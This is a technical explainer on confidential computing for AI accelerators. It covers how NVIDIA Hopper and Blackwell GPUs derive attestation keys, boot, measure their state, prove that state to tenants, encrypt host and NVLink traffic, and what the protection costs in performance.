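The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, makes a chip's keys depend on its measurements. The chip starts with a unique secret, S₀. Each stage then combines its own secret with a hash of the next stage's code and configuration:

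Sₙ₊₁ = KDF(Sₙ, H(next code, next configuration))

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that turns a secret and another input into a new secret. Each stage passes on only the new secret and erases its own. The last stage uses its secret to generate the attestation key.

The example chip has three stages of firmware after its ROM: a loader A, system firmware B and attestation firmware C, with configurations a, b and c. The loader measures a debug bit, d, together with B. The table compares two boots with identical firmware, one with the debug port closed and one with it open.

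| Step | Port closed (d = 0) | Port open (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ROM measures the loader | S₁ = KDF(S₀, H(A, a)) | S₁, the same value |
| Loader measures the system firmware and the debug bit | S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(B, b, 0)) | S₂′ = KDF(S₁, H(B, b, 1)) |
| System firmware measures the attestation firmware | S₃ = KDF(S₂, H(C, c)) | S₃′ = KDF(S₂′, H(C, c)) |
| Attestation firmware generates its key | K, from S₃ | K′, from S₃′ |

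One changed bit produces a different attestation key, even though the attestation firmware and its own configuration are the same in both boots. Someone who reads S₃′ through the open debug port still cannot work out K, because that requires S₁, which the loader erased before the system firmware started.

K′ is still a properly certified key. Usually, each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's public key and lists the measurements in it. The certificate for K′ therefore leads back to the manufacturer, as K's does, but it lists the debug bit as 1. A verifier that checked the signatures but not the measurements would accept both keys.

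The derivation is deterministic, so the same firmware and settings produce the same key at every boot. An attacker who extracts K once can keep signing reports with it after the machine restarts. If the leak came from a flaw in B, the vendor can fix B. The fix changes B's hash and every secret derived after it, and the attacker cannot compute the new values from S₂. But an attacker who has S₁ can compute the secrets for any version of B, so the vendor must replace the loader as well. If S₀ leaks, no update can help, because the chip cannot change S₀.

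NVIDIA's GPUs follow a similar pattern. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives its attestation key pair from its fused secret and particular firmware measurements. They don't mention settings as an input. If settings aren't used, an H100 with a changed debug setting would keep the same attestation key, and the tenant would have to notice the change in the measurements.

### The boot sequence of a Hopper GPU

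NVIDIA has not published a full specification of how its GPUs boot in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for the H100 by combining NVIDIA's patents and talks with its open-source driver, which they modified to record how it starts each processor on the GPU. The overall order comes from an NVIDIA engineer's answers in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, where a user had asked whether SEC2 and the GPU's root of trust are one component:

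1. **External root of trust, if the board has one.** This is a separate Microchip controller, the CEC1736. It controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's firmware, including any updates to it, and it authenticates the firmware for the next processor.
2. **Foundation Security Processor (FSP).** This processor is on the GPU itself. Its boot ROM authenticates the same firmware a second time.
3. **GPU System Processor (GSP).** This processor initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It also answers the driver's requests.
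4. **SEC2.** This security processor verifies and decrypts data and commands that arrive from the confidential virtual machine (CVM).

On a board without the Microchip controller, only the FSP's ROM checks the FSP's firmware. The ROM starts as soon as the GPU has power and does not need the host CPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. By the time the driver loads, the FSP has booted and is waiting for commands.

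The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without rewriting the flash. It consists of two files, a small loader (GSP-FMC) and the main firmware (GSP-RM), and the GPU loads them in this order:

1. The driver copies both files into ordinary system memory, because the GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
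3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and starts it.
4. The loader reserves space in GPU memory, copies the main firmware there and verifies it.
5. The loader points the GSP at the verified firmware, which then starts.

The files pass through system memory, which the host can write to. If the FSP verified the loader there and copied it afterwards, a hostile host could replace the file between the two steps. Copying first means that the FSP checks the same bytes it will run.

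The driver supplies the public key in step 2, and a signature proves nothing if the sender can choose the key that verifies it. The FSP must therefore compare that key with something already inside the chip, as Caliptra does with the key hashes in its fuses. The Linux kernel documentation describes the signature check but not this comparison.

On the earlier Ampere generation, the driver had to extract code from the GPU's video BIOS (the firmware in its flash) and then coordinate SEC2 and the GSP through several stages. On Hopper, the driver sends one message and waits for the FSP to report success or an error.

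### Which processor does what

NVIDIA's accounts differ on which processor sets up confidential mode and which signs the attestation report. Gu and colleagues compare the company's patents with a 2023 talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, *Hopper Confidential Computing*.

| NVIDIA's account | Sets up confidential mode | Signs the attestation report |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 talk, as Gu and colleagues describe it | FSP | FSP |
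| Patents | SEC2 | SEC2 |
| Forum answers | Not discussed | An isolated partition of the GSP |

Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA moved functions from one processor to another as its designs changed. The talk's slides are consistent with this, since they show SEC2 in the diagram of an Ampere GPU and the FSP in the diagrams of Hopper. The patent application is weak evidence of what a particular product does, because it claims priority from March 2022, a year before the talk, and allows different engines to carry out the functions it describes.

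The forum answer is the most specific account of report signing, and the certificates lend it some support. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU's identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. This is hard to reconcile with a detail they take from the patents, that only SEC2 can read the device identity key.

The accounts also differ on which component is the root of trust. The engineer on the forum regards the Microchip controller as the root because it runs first, whereas the Linux kernel documentation describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust. In the patent application, SEC2 can be the root of trust.

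Gu and colleagues argue that security is the same whether the FSP or SEC2 does these jobs, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That is correct for a tenant who has to trust the whole GPU or none of it, but the choice of processor matters more once somebody finds a bug. The GSP runs a large body of firmware and handles messages from outside, so a signing key there would be more exposed than one in a processor with few other duties. According to the forum thread, one partition of the GSP parses the messages and another signs them, so a bug in the parser should leave the key safe as long as the isolation between the partitions holds.

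It is also unclear how the GSP starts on Blackwell. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start it, through a process like the FSP's. The Linux kernel documentation describes the FSP route for both Hopper and Blackwell and rules out any involvement of SEC2. The two accounts could both be right, because Gu and colleagues present the SEC2 route as an additional option. However, they tested only the H100, and the documentation warns that its contents may change. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the later Rubin platform as supporting confidential computing.

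Outsiders have trouble settling such questions because they cannot inspect the firmware. Census Labs' *challenging the boundaries of cc* reports on tests of H100s in Google's cloud. Attestation mostly worked as expected, but the evaluators could not independently verify the firmware that the whole chain of trust depends on.

### An accelerator with a published design

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, by Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (USENIX Annual Technical Conference, 2023), describes security extensions for the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an AI accelerator made by the British company Graphcore. A hardware root of trust produces the attestation and controls the start of protected jobs. Encryption engines on the chip work at the full speed of the PCIe link, and code and data stay encrypted everywhere outside the chip.

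Graphcore used compiler and runtime software to prepare encrypted jobs for the IPU, so the IPU, unlike the H100, did not need a TEE in the host's CPU. In tests on a development board, the extensions slowed standard training workloads by less than 5 per cent.

Graphcore built experimental support for the extensions into its GC200 chip. SoftBank bought the company in July 2024. The design is now mainly useful as a precedent, because it shows that an accelerator maker can publish how its protection works and let outsiders examine the reasoning, although a buyer would still have had to trust that the chip matched the published design.

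### What a Hopper GPU measures

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the kinds of state that the H100 measures, which include settings as well as firmware:

| Kind of state | Examples |
|---|---|
| Settings from manufacture | Fuses that control debugging, firmware revocation and confidential features |
| Firmware in flash | Code from the video BIOS and the tables that initialise the device |
| Firmware from the driver | Code for the security processors |
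| Hardware after initialisation | PCIe firewalls and debug interfaces |
| Runtime state | Production or development policy, and whether each engine is in secure mode |
| Dynamic state | Engine settings that drivers or other software write |

The attestation report also records the GPU's mode. The measurements of the firewalls and debug interfaces are especially valuable because they cover what the firmware actually set up.

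### What a measurement can miss

A measurement describes a piece of code or a setting at the moment the chip measured it. If the code or setting changes afterwards, the recorded value stays the same until the chip measures it again.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's hardware prevents anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. The host also cannot change the confidential mode while a tenant is running, because the change requires a reset, after which the tenant's driver has to establish a new session.

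Other settings can change while the GPU is running. If an attacker opens a firewall after the tenant checks one report and closes it before the next, both reports could look normal. The tenant would see the change only if the GPU recorded it at the time, in its event log or by extending a measurement. The attacker would first need a flaw in the trusted firmware or a way to reach the firewall's register, since the GPU blocks the host from most registers. The tenant can request a report at any time, and the NVIDIA patent application suggests repeating attestation throughout the virtual machine's life. More frequent checks catch a lasting change sooner but can still miss a brief one.

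A setting can also be wrong from the start without affecting any measurement. A large chip contains many small controllers. If one with unmeasured firmware incorrectly sets a register that matters for security, such as one that controls which die receives a memory write, the hashes of all the measured firmware would still be correct. The H100 would detect incorrect settings in the firewalls and debug interfaces, but only because NVIDIA chose to measure them directly.

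No chip can measure all of its settings. The H100's main window for control registers covers 16 megabytes, or about 4.2 million four-byte positions, while its attestation report has 64 measurement records. Most of the positions are probably unused, and one record can cover several related settings. But many registers change in normal operation, and the vendor would have to publish an acceptable value for each one it measured. Someone therefore has to choose which registers to measure, and a verifier cannot detect a bad choice from the report.

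Flaws in correctly signed code are even harder to detect, because discovering a flaw does not change the code's hash. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver and GPU left some details of their messages unencrypted in memory that the host could read. The genuine software worked this way, so comparing hashes would not have exposed the flaw.

An attacker may also exploit a bug without changing the code. If a security processor mishandles a malformed message, the attacker might alter the data it relies on and make genuine instructions do something their author never intended. Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware" does not cover this kind of attack, even if it is true of the code. The vendor can reject the faulty version by revoking it or raising the minimum version number, but only after somebody has found the flaw.

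## Checking an accelerator's attestation report

After an accelerator has booted and recorded its measurements, someone outside the machine has to decide whether to trust it. NVIDIA publishes a procedure for this. According to its *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the steps are identical for a single Blackwell GPU and a single Hopper GPU.

### From challenge to result

Gu and colleagues traced most of the procedure on an H100. It has seven steps:

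1. **Send a challenge.** The verifier generates a nonce, a random 32-byte number that it uses only once.
2. **Obtain the report.** The driver passes the nonce to the GPU over the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard by which components authenticate each other and exchange measurements. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of its driver and firmware.
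3. **Check the certificates.** Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its identity. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The verifier replaces that root certificate with its own copy.
4. **Check for revocation.** The verifier asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
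5. **Verify the signature.** The verifier checks the report against the public key in the attestation certificate.
6. **Fetch the reference values.** The verifier downloads one signed file for the driver version and another for the video BIOS version. It checks each file's certificates, revocation status and signature.
7. **Compare the measurements.** The verifier compares the records with the values that the two files allow.

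Each step blocks a different deception. The error codes below are those of NVIDIA's remote verification service, from NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

| Step | Deception it prevents | What the verifier sees if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Replaying a report from an earlier boot | Code 4010, nonce not matching |
| Report | Claiming protection without producing any evidence | A timeout or a missing report |
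| Certificates | Passing off an emulated GPU that signs with its own key | Code 4014, chain does not belong to NVIDIA |
| Revocation | Using a key that NVIDIA has withdrawn | Code 5002, certificate revoked |
| Signature | Editing the measurements on their way to the verifier | Code 4013, invalid signature |
| Reference values | Supplying a forged list that approves altered firmware | Code 5013, invalid signature on the list |
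| Comparison | Running a genuine GPU with altered firmware or settings | The numbers of the records that differ |

The verifier needs its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could forge an entire chain in which every signature was correct. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. This stops an attacker from pairing a certificate issued for one firmware state with a report from another.

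Revocation matters because the GPU's certificates practically never expire. Intel (2026) published a sample result for a Blackwell GPU from Trust Authority, its service for checking CPUs and GPUs together. In that sample, the GPU's certificate chain expires at the end of the year 9999, whereas the certificates for the reference files expire in 2027. If a GPU's identity key leaked, verifiers would keep accepting it until NVIDIA revoked it. The request for revocation status carries its own nonce, so the host cannot replay an answer from before the revocation.

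A check can fail even when nobody has attacked the machine. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer pointed out that NVIDIA's service had no reference file for one version of the H200's video BIOS. A GPU with that version might be sound, but a verifier would have nothing to compare its BIOS with.

Despite their name, the "driver" reference values cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a forum user reported that the GPU still passed after they loaded a modified driver, and the reply confirmed that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. Leaving the driver unchecked would be a serious gap, because it negotiates the keys that protect the link to the GPU. The tenant has to verify the driver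 through the CPU's attestation of the CVM. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* advises customers to turn on Secure Boot for the virtual machine, so that it loads only signed drivers.

After the attestation report passes verification, software in the CVM can set the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) notes that this state does not appear in the attestation report. This setting keeps a program from starting too early, but it gives a remote tenant no evidence that anybody checked the GPU.

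### Valid signatures, one wrong measurement

A real case from Google's cloud shows how a verifier should handle a mismatch. A customer named lripoll96 (2026), in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, described an H100 attached to a CVM that restarted automatically on 2 March 2026. The customer ran NVIDIA's verifier with a nonce, and the checks came out as follows:

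- The nonce in the report matched the challenge.
- All the certificates were valid, and NVIDIA had revoked none of them.
- The signature on the report was valid.
- The reference files matched the driver and video BIOS versions, and their signatures were valid.
- Measurement record 9, which covers firmware, should have begun with 4b3ed0f8. The GPU reported a value beginning with c80a9b62.

One wrong record was enough to make the overall result a failure, so the right decision is to withhold the decryption key. The signatures show that a genuine GPU produced the report, and the mismatch shows that the GPU was in a state NVIDIA's list does not include, but neither shows how it got into that state.

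The same two values had appeared after a reboot on 19 February, which makes random corruption unlikely. An attack is still possible, because altered firmware would also produce the same hash each time. The customer could not look up what record 9 covers, because NVIDIA's reference files give the records only generic numbered names.

Google Cloud lists the mismatch at record 9 as a known fault that it is working with NVIDIA to fix. Stopping the virtual machine and starting it again clears the fault, but rebooting it from inside does not. So the tenant should stop and start the machine, send a new challenge, and release the key only if every record matches. Adding the unexpected value to a private list of exceptions would be quicker, but the tenant would be approving firmware that it cannot identify.

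NVIDIA has documented another harmless cause. On some Hopper GPUs, the company disables faulty memory channels by burning fuses, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA advises upgrading to driver 550.127.05 or later, because earlier versions do not recognise the repaired state as valid. An operator who had tampered with a GPU could blame either of these faults. Tenants can protect themselves by insisting on a clean result after the published remedy is applied, whatever the operator's explanation.

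### Matching measurements, an old challenge

Suppose an operator boots a GPU in full confidential mode on Monday, requests a report with a nonce beginning 51c0, and saves the report. On Tuesday, the operator restarts the GPU in development mode and rents it to a tenant.

The tenant sends a new nonce, beginning e83f. A new report would reveal the change of mode, so the operator returns Monday's report instead. Its certificates are valid, its signature is correct and every measurement matches, because the report was accurate on Monday. But its nonce begins 51c0 instead of e83f, so the tenant refuses to send the key.

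The operator cannot edit the nonce, because the signature covers it. The operator also cannot collect a report for every nonce in advance, since a 32-byte nonce has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

This protection can fail if the tenant leaves the comparison to somebody else. NVIDIA's remote service checks that the nonce in the report matches the nonce in the request. If the operator makes the request, it can submit an old report with its original nonce. This check would pass, and the operator could obtain a newly signed result for the old report. To catch this, the tenant must compare the nonce in the result with the one it sent. Intel treats the nonce field as informational and does not recommend using it in an appraisal policy, so the tenant's own program has to make the comparison.

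In CENSUS's test setup, a server inside the CVM, not the remote client, generated the nonce for the GPU's attestation report. This was reasonable because the client had already attested that server with its own nonce and tied the server's encryption certificate to the result. Without that step, the client would have relied on an unattested server to confirm that the GPU's report was new.

Even a fresh report does not show which machine the GPU is in, so an operator could attempt a relay attack, in which a genuine GPU elsewhere answers the challenge.

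### Whom the tenant has to trust

The tenant can run the checks itself or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result. Either way, the tenant has to trust NVIDIA. The choice only changes which other parties the tenant relies on.

A "local" verifier often runs inside the CVM, next to the GPU. A remote tenant then receives only the result, and must confirm that the CVM is running an unmodified copy of the verifier before trusting it. Google Cloud offers an open-source tool that can save the evidence to a file and verify it separately. The tenant can move the file to its own computer and verify it there, so the operator cannot change the result.

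Local verification still depends on NVIDIA's servers. Intel offers a local GPU verifier for Trust Authority, but it gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows queries from April 2025 that retrieved this data without an account, although the sample commands in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* include a developer key. A tenant on an isolated network could store the reference files in advance, but a stored revocation status would not reflect any keys NVIDIA revoked later.

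NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* labels the company's remote service the "Most Secure" option. The service runs in an attested enclave in the cloud, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to it. The label is fair if the alternative is a verifier in a CVM that nobody has checked, because the operator cannot forge NVIDIA's signature on a result. It is less convincing when compared with a verifier on the tenant's own computer, which would apply the same reference values without relying on another signing key and more software that has to work correctly. The remote service also collects the caller's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so NVIDIA can see who is checking which GPU.

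A tenant who uses Intel's service in its usual configuration relies on both companies, because Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. CENSUS also found and reported a bug in Intel's service. In its report, CENSUS warns that a tenant who accepts a result without comparing it with the original evidence moves the root of trust from the hardware to the service.

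The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre designs, describes an arrangement in which a party other than the vendor certifies a device's identity key when it receives the device. Verifiers can then trace reports to that party's root certificate instead of the vendor's. This suits a cloud company that wants to recognise its own machines, but it does not help a tenant who distrusts that company.

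### Writing an appraisal policy

A genuine GPU in a weak state can still produce a valid report, so the report must be tested separately against an appraisal policy, the tenant's list of the states it will accept. In *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a user's software reported that the GPU had attested successfully, then rejected the result because one field did not satisfy the policy.

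NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields that a policy can use. A tenant handling valuable weights should require at least these:

| Field | Value to require | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement result | Success | Altered firmware and development mode |
| Debug status | Disabled | A GPU with its debug facilities open |
| Secure boot | True | A GPU that did not enforce firmware signatures |
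| Hardware model | The expected chip | A different or older GPU |
| Driver and video BIOS versions | The tenant's minimum or later | Genuine releases with known flaws |
| Certificate status | Valid, with no warning | A GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has suspended |

NVIDIA's list has no separate field for confidential mode. If the mode is off, the verifier may be unable to retrieve a report. NVIDIA says development mode can show up as a measurement mismatch, which is why the tenant must not excuse mismatches. The server that CENSUS built also checked directly whether confidential computing was on and whether the GPU was in development mode. This extra check is useful, but its result comes from software in the CVM and is only as reliable as that software.

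Version numbers need a separate rule because a verifier compares each GPU with the reference file for whatever version the GPU reports. An old release therefore still matches its reference values until NVIDIA revokes them. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give 96.00.D9.00 as the minimum video BIOS for confidential mode on an H100 with a single GPU per CVM. The GPU in lripoll96's report had version 96.00.CF.00.01, which is older (the numbers are hexadecimal), but it still passed attestation on 1 March, the day before the failure. Versions below NVIDIA's minimum for enabling the mode are not necessarily unsafe, but the case shows that passing attestation does not guarantee that a GPU meets the minimum.

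Intel's sample policies require exact versions, such as driver 590.48.01. This is simpler and stricter than setting a minimum version, but after a routine driver update, every GPU fails attestation until the tenant edits the policy.

A policy also has to handle missing values. In lripoll96's output, the debug and secure-boot fields were both empty, which the customer attributed to a known NVIDIA bug. A rule that rejected only GPUs with debugging enabled would have let the empty field through. Intel's samples avoid this by accepting a GPU only if each field in the rule has the required value. Such a rule might reject a sound GPU because of a reporting bug, but that is a less serious mistake than sending a key to an unsafe one.

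The result format can cause similar trouble. NVIDIA's current format marks matching measurements as "success", but an older format from the remote service marks them as "comparison-successful", so a policy written for one format would reject every result in the other.

The GPU's result is not enough on its own, either. In Intel's sample combined report, two GPUs pass every check, but the CPU protection on the same machine has the status "OutOfDate" and six security advisories listed against it. A policy that checked only the overall GPU result would accept this machine.

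### What other makers publish

NVIDIA's procedure has gaps, but an outsider can obtain a signed report from a particular GPU, download the reference values and compare the two. The other large accelerator makers have published less about how a customer could do this.

In a July 2026 brochure for its MI455X GPU, AMD (2026) lists device identity based on DICE, along with device and runtime attestation. AMD's launch statement for the wider MI400 series (AMD, 2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs. Neither document names a public verifier or a source of reference values, so a customer could not check an attestation report using them alone. For the MA35D, a video-processing card, AMD's *SPDM Attestation* does explain how to obtain measurements and generate a file of reference values.

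Google uses attestation in Private AI Compute, a cloud service that runs its models on users' personal data. Google describes a hardened platform for its TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Only attested workloads run on its trusted machines, which also attest to one another before exchanging data. Google considers the platform's protection comparable to a typical TEE's.

Google's machines attest to one another, but that alone does not give an outsider a TPU report to check. The public evidence includes an audit that Google commissioned from a security firm, NCC Group (2025). Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, and their scope included the TPU platform. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that they found a timing leak in a network relay, not in the TPUs, that could identify users under certain conditions. Auditors can examine design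 and code that a hash does not reveal, but this audit describes the system as it was in 2025, so a user cannot rely on it to check what the TPU handling today's request has loaded.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes the Trainium accelerator, documents attestation for its virtual machines. *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains how an outside service can check the certificates and signature on a document from the AWS hypervisor. AWS recommends a nonce to stop an impersonator from reusing an old document. This procedure lets a customer check a virtual machine, not a report signed by a Trainium chip. It also requires the customer to trust the AWS hypervisor, whereas a CVM is meant to remove that requirement.

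Intel's Trust Authority guide to GPU attestation covers only NVIDIA's products, not Intel's own Gaudi accelerator. Intel's service can still check the CPU beside a Gaudi.

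## Connecting the accelerator to its host and to other accelerators

A GPU can pass every check while the tenant's data is exposed elsewhere. The weights first reach the CVM, where software decrypts them, and then cross the PCIe link to the GPU. If the model is too large for one GPU, data also crosses the links between GPUs. The CVM can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the CVM also controls the GPU.

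### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

The CVM and the GPU need secret keys that the host never learns. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the CVM, opens an SPDM session with the GPU System Processor (GSP) before the GSP's main firmware starts. SPDM uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read:

1. The driver picks a temporary secret number x and sends the public value gˣ.
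2. The GPU picks its own secret y and returns gʸ, with a signature over the messages so far.
3. The driver checks the signature against the GPU's certificate.
4. Both sides compute gˣʸ and derive the same master secret from it.

The host carries these messages and can read gˣ and gʸ, but it cannot feasibly compute gˣʸ from them. It also cannot replace gʸ with its own value, because it cannot produce the GPU's signature.

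The two sides then derive a separate key for each type of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies, with one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, with one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Notices of two kinds of memory fault | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from applications and from drivers, with an encryption key and a signing key for each | 4 |
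| SEC2 | Orders to erase memory, with an encryption key and a signing key | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with one key per direction for applications and one per direction for drivers, on each engine | 32 |

Separate keys limit the damage from a leak. Someone who obtained one copy engine's key for incoming application data could read that traffic but not forge commands to the GSP. One of the 44 keys is not used yet, because the driver signs its commands to erase memory but does not encrypt them.

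Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every encryption, so if the host replays an old message, it no longer matches the counter and the GPU rejects it. A counter value must never repeat under the same key, so each key can encrypt only a limited number of messages. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August 2025 release notes that transfers fail when an H100's counter runs out. That release could not replace keys during a session on Blackwell or on groups of Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA's remedy for the Hopper groups was to shut down the CVM and start it again.

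### Moving data through a staging buffer

The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory. Data instead passes through a staging buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all reach. To load a block of weights:

1. Software in the CVM encrypts the block with a copy engine's key and adds an authentication tag, a short value that reveals any change to the ciphertext.
2. The software writes the ciphertext and the tag to the staging buffer.
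3. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe and checks the tag.
4. If the tag is correct, the engine decrypts the block into the protected region of GPU memory.

Results return the same way under a different key. The host can copy or delete the ciphertext, but it cannot read the block or alter it without detection. It can still read some metadata about the transfers.

Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this sequence for application data, because NVIDIA's CUDA software, which runs programs on the GPU, is closed source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* supports the inference. Its tests recorded 17,505 calls to a decryption routine in the CVM while 8.25 gibibytes moved there from a GPU. The calls averaged 517 kilobytes each, which matched the buffer size. Only about one CPU core's worth of encryption ran at a time for each GPU, which limited large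 transfers to about 10 gigabytes per second.

### Giving the GPU direct access to private memory

Intel and AMD have designed a more direct route that removes the staging buffer and the software encryption. It combines SPDM with two other standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device joins and leaves a CVM.

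The host first asks to assign a GPU to a CVM. A trusted security manager on the CPU side then contacts its counterpart in the GPU, checks the GPU's identity and measurements, and passes the evidence to the CVM. TDISP locks the GPU's configuration before the CVM decides whether to accept the GPU, so the host cannot present one configuration and then switch to another. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly.

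Intel and AMD both use the IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach, to enforce access limits. In Intel's TDX Connect, the TDX module manages the address translations, and a marker bit identifies trusted PCIe packets. In AMD's SEV-TIO, the IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security attributes.

Direct access is faster than a staging buffer, but it lets a compromised GPU read any private memory that the CVM has opened to it, rather than only the data the CVM sends. TDX Connect therefore requires the CVM to include the device in its trusted computing base.

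Software support is still incomplete. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers. Linux 6.19 added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. The June 2026 Blackwell benchmark used a newer driver and Linux 7.0, and reported that TDISP support was not yet shipping for that combination. A tenant should assume that a rented Blackwell GPU uses staging buffers unless the provider can document otherwise.

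### Protecting the links between GPUs

NVIDIA's first confidential mode allowed one GPU per CVM, which is too little memory for the largest models. Protection for groups of GPUs came in stages:

| Configuration | Protected group | CPU-to-GPU traffic | GPU-to-GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One GPU | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Eight GPUs and four switches | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
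| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Eight GPUs in the June 2026 benchmark | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVLink is NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, and NVSwitch chips route its traffic. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves this traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. An attacker who intercepted it at a switch or along a link might read or alter a model's intermediate results. The mode assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one CVM, which keeps other tenants off the links, so the attackers who could exploit this gap are mainly those with physical access.

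Blackwell closes the gap by encrypting NVLink, but it did not do so at first. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited Blackwell's confidential mode to one GPU per CVM. The benchmark run ten months later used eight B200s with encrypted links.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 would extend confidential computing to a whole rack, covering the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections. NVIDIA also makes the Vera CPU, so a tenant would depend on one company for both ends of the protected path.

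Traffic between separate servers or racks is harder to protect efficiently. Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU. Data for a GPU in another server therefore has to travel through both servers' CPUs, using the slow encrypted path at each end. This affects training runs that span many servers and services that process prompts on one group of machines and generate the replies on another.

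### What the protection costs

The company Confidential.ai ran the Blackwell benchmark on a machine with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. For each comparison, it ran the same model on the same machine and disks twice, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once with both protections off.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% lower throughput |
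| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, ten combinations of prompt and reply length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and reply length | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Eight GPUs, same model, 256-token replies | 14.4% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit dense model | 13% longer per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit dense model | 24% longer per step |

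The paper's headline figure of 1 to 3 per cent overhead for inference is therefore achievable, but it depends on the software and workload. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost the same speed in both modes, and most of the overhead comes from communication.

The encrypted command path is one source of delay. Launching a piece of work on the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step and submitted it as a single unit, the ratio fell to 1.04. The paper attributes the slowdown to the launches, but 181 launches at 12 extra microseconds each account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added to the step. Some of the delay must have another cause, or launches must take longer in a full step than they do alone.

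Standard serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for that copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate software thread let the two overlap again and removed most of the performance loss on a single GPU.

Encrypting NVLink slows a workload more when its GPUs exchange more data. Transfers between GPUs lost 11 to 18 per cent of their bandwidth, and the delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In an all-reduce, an operation that combines results from every GPU, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of about 16 per cent, although the paper's table lists it as 10. The slowdown is smaller for long replies because most of the communication that doesn't overlap with computation happens while the GPUs process the prompt, and a long reply spreads that delay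 over more tokens.

Loading a model is much slower with protection. The benchmark measured CPU-to-GPU transfers at 51.6 gigabytes per second without protection and between 3.5 and 10 with it, depending on the test. At those speeds, a 140-gigabyte model would load in about 3 seconds without protection and 14 to 40 seconds with it. The delay matters little for a service that runs for days, but more for one that frequently swaps models. The benchmark did not measure the time for attestation or for starting the CVM.

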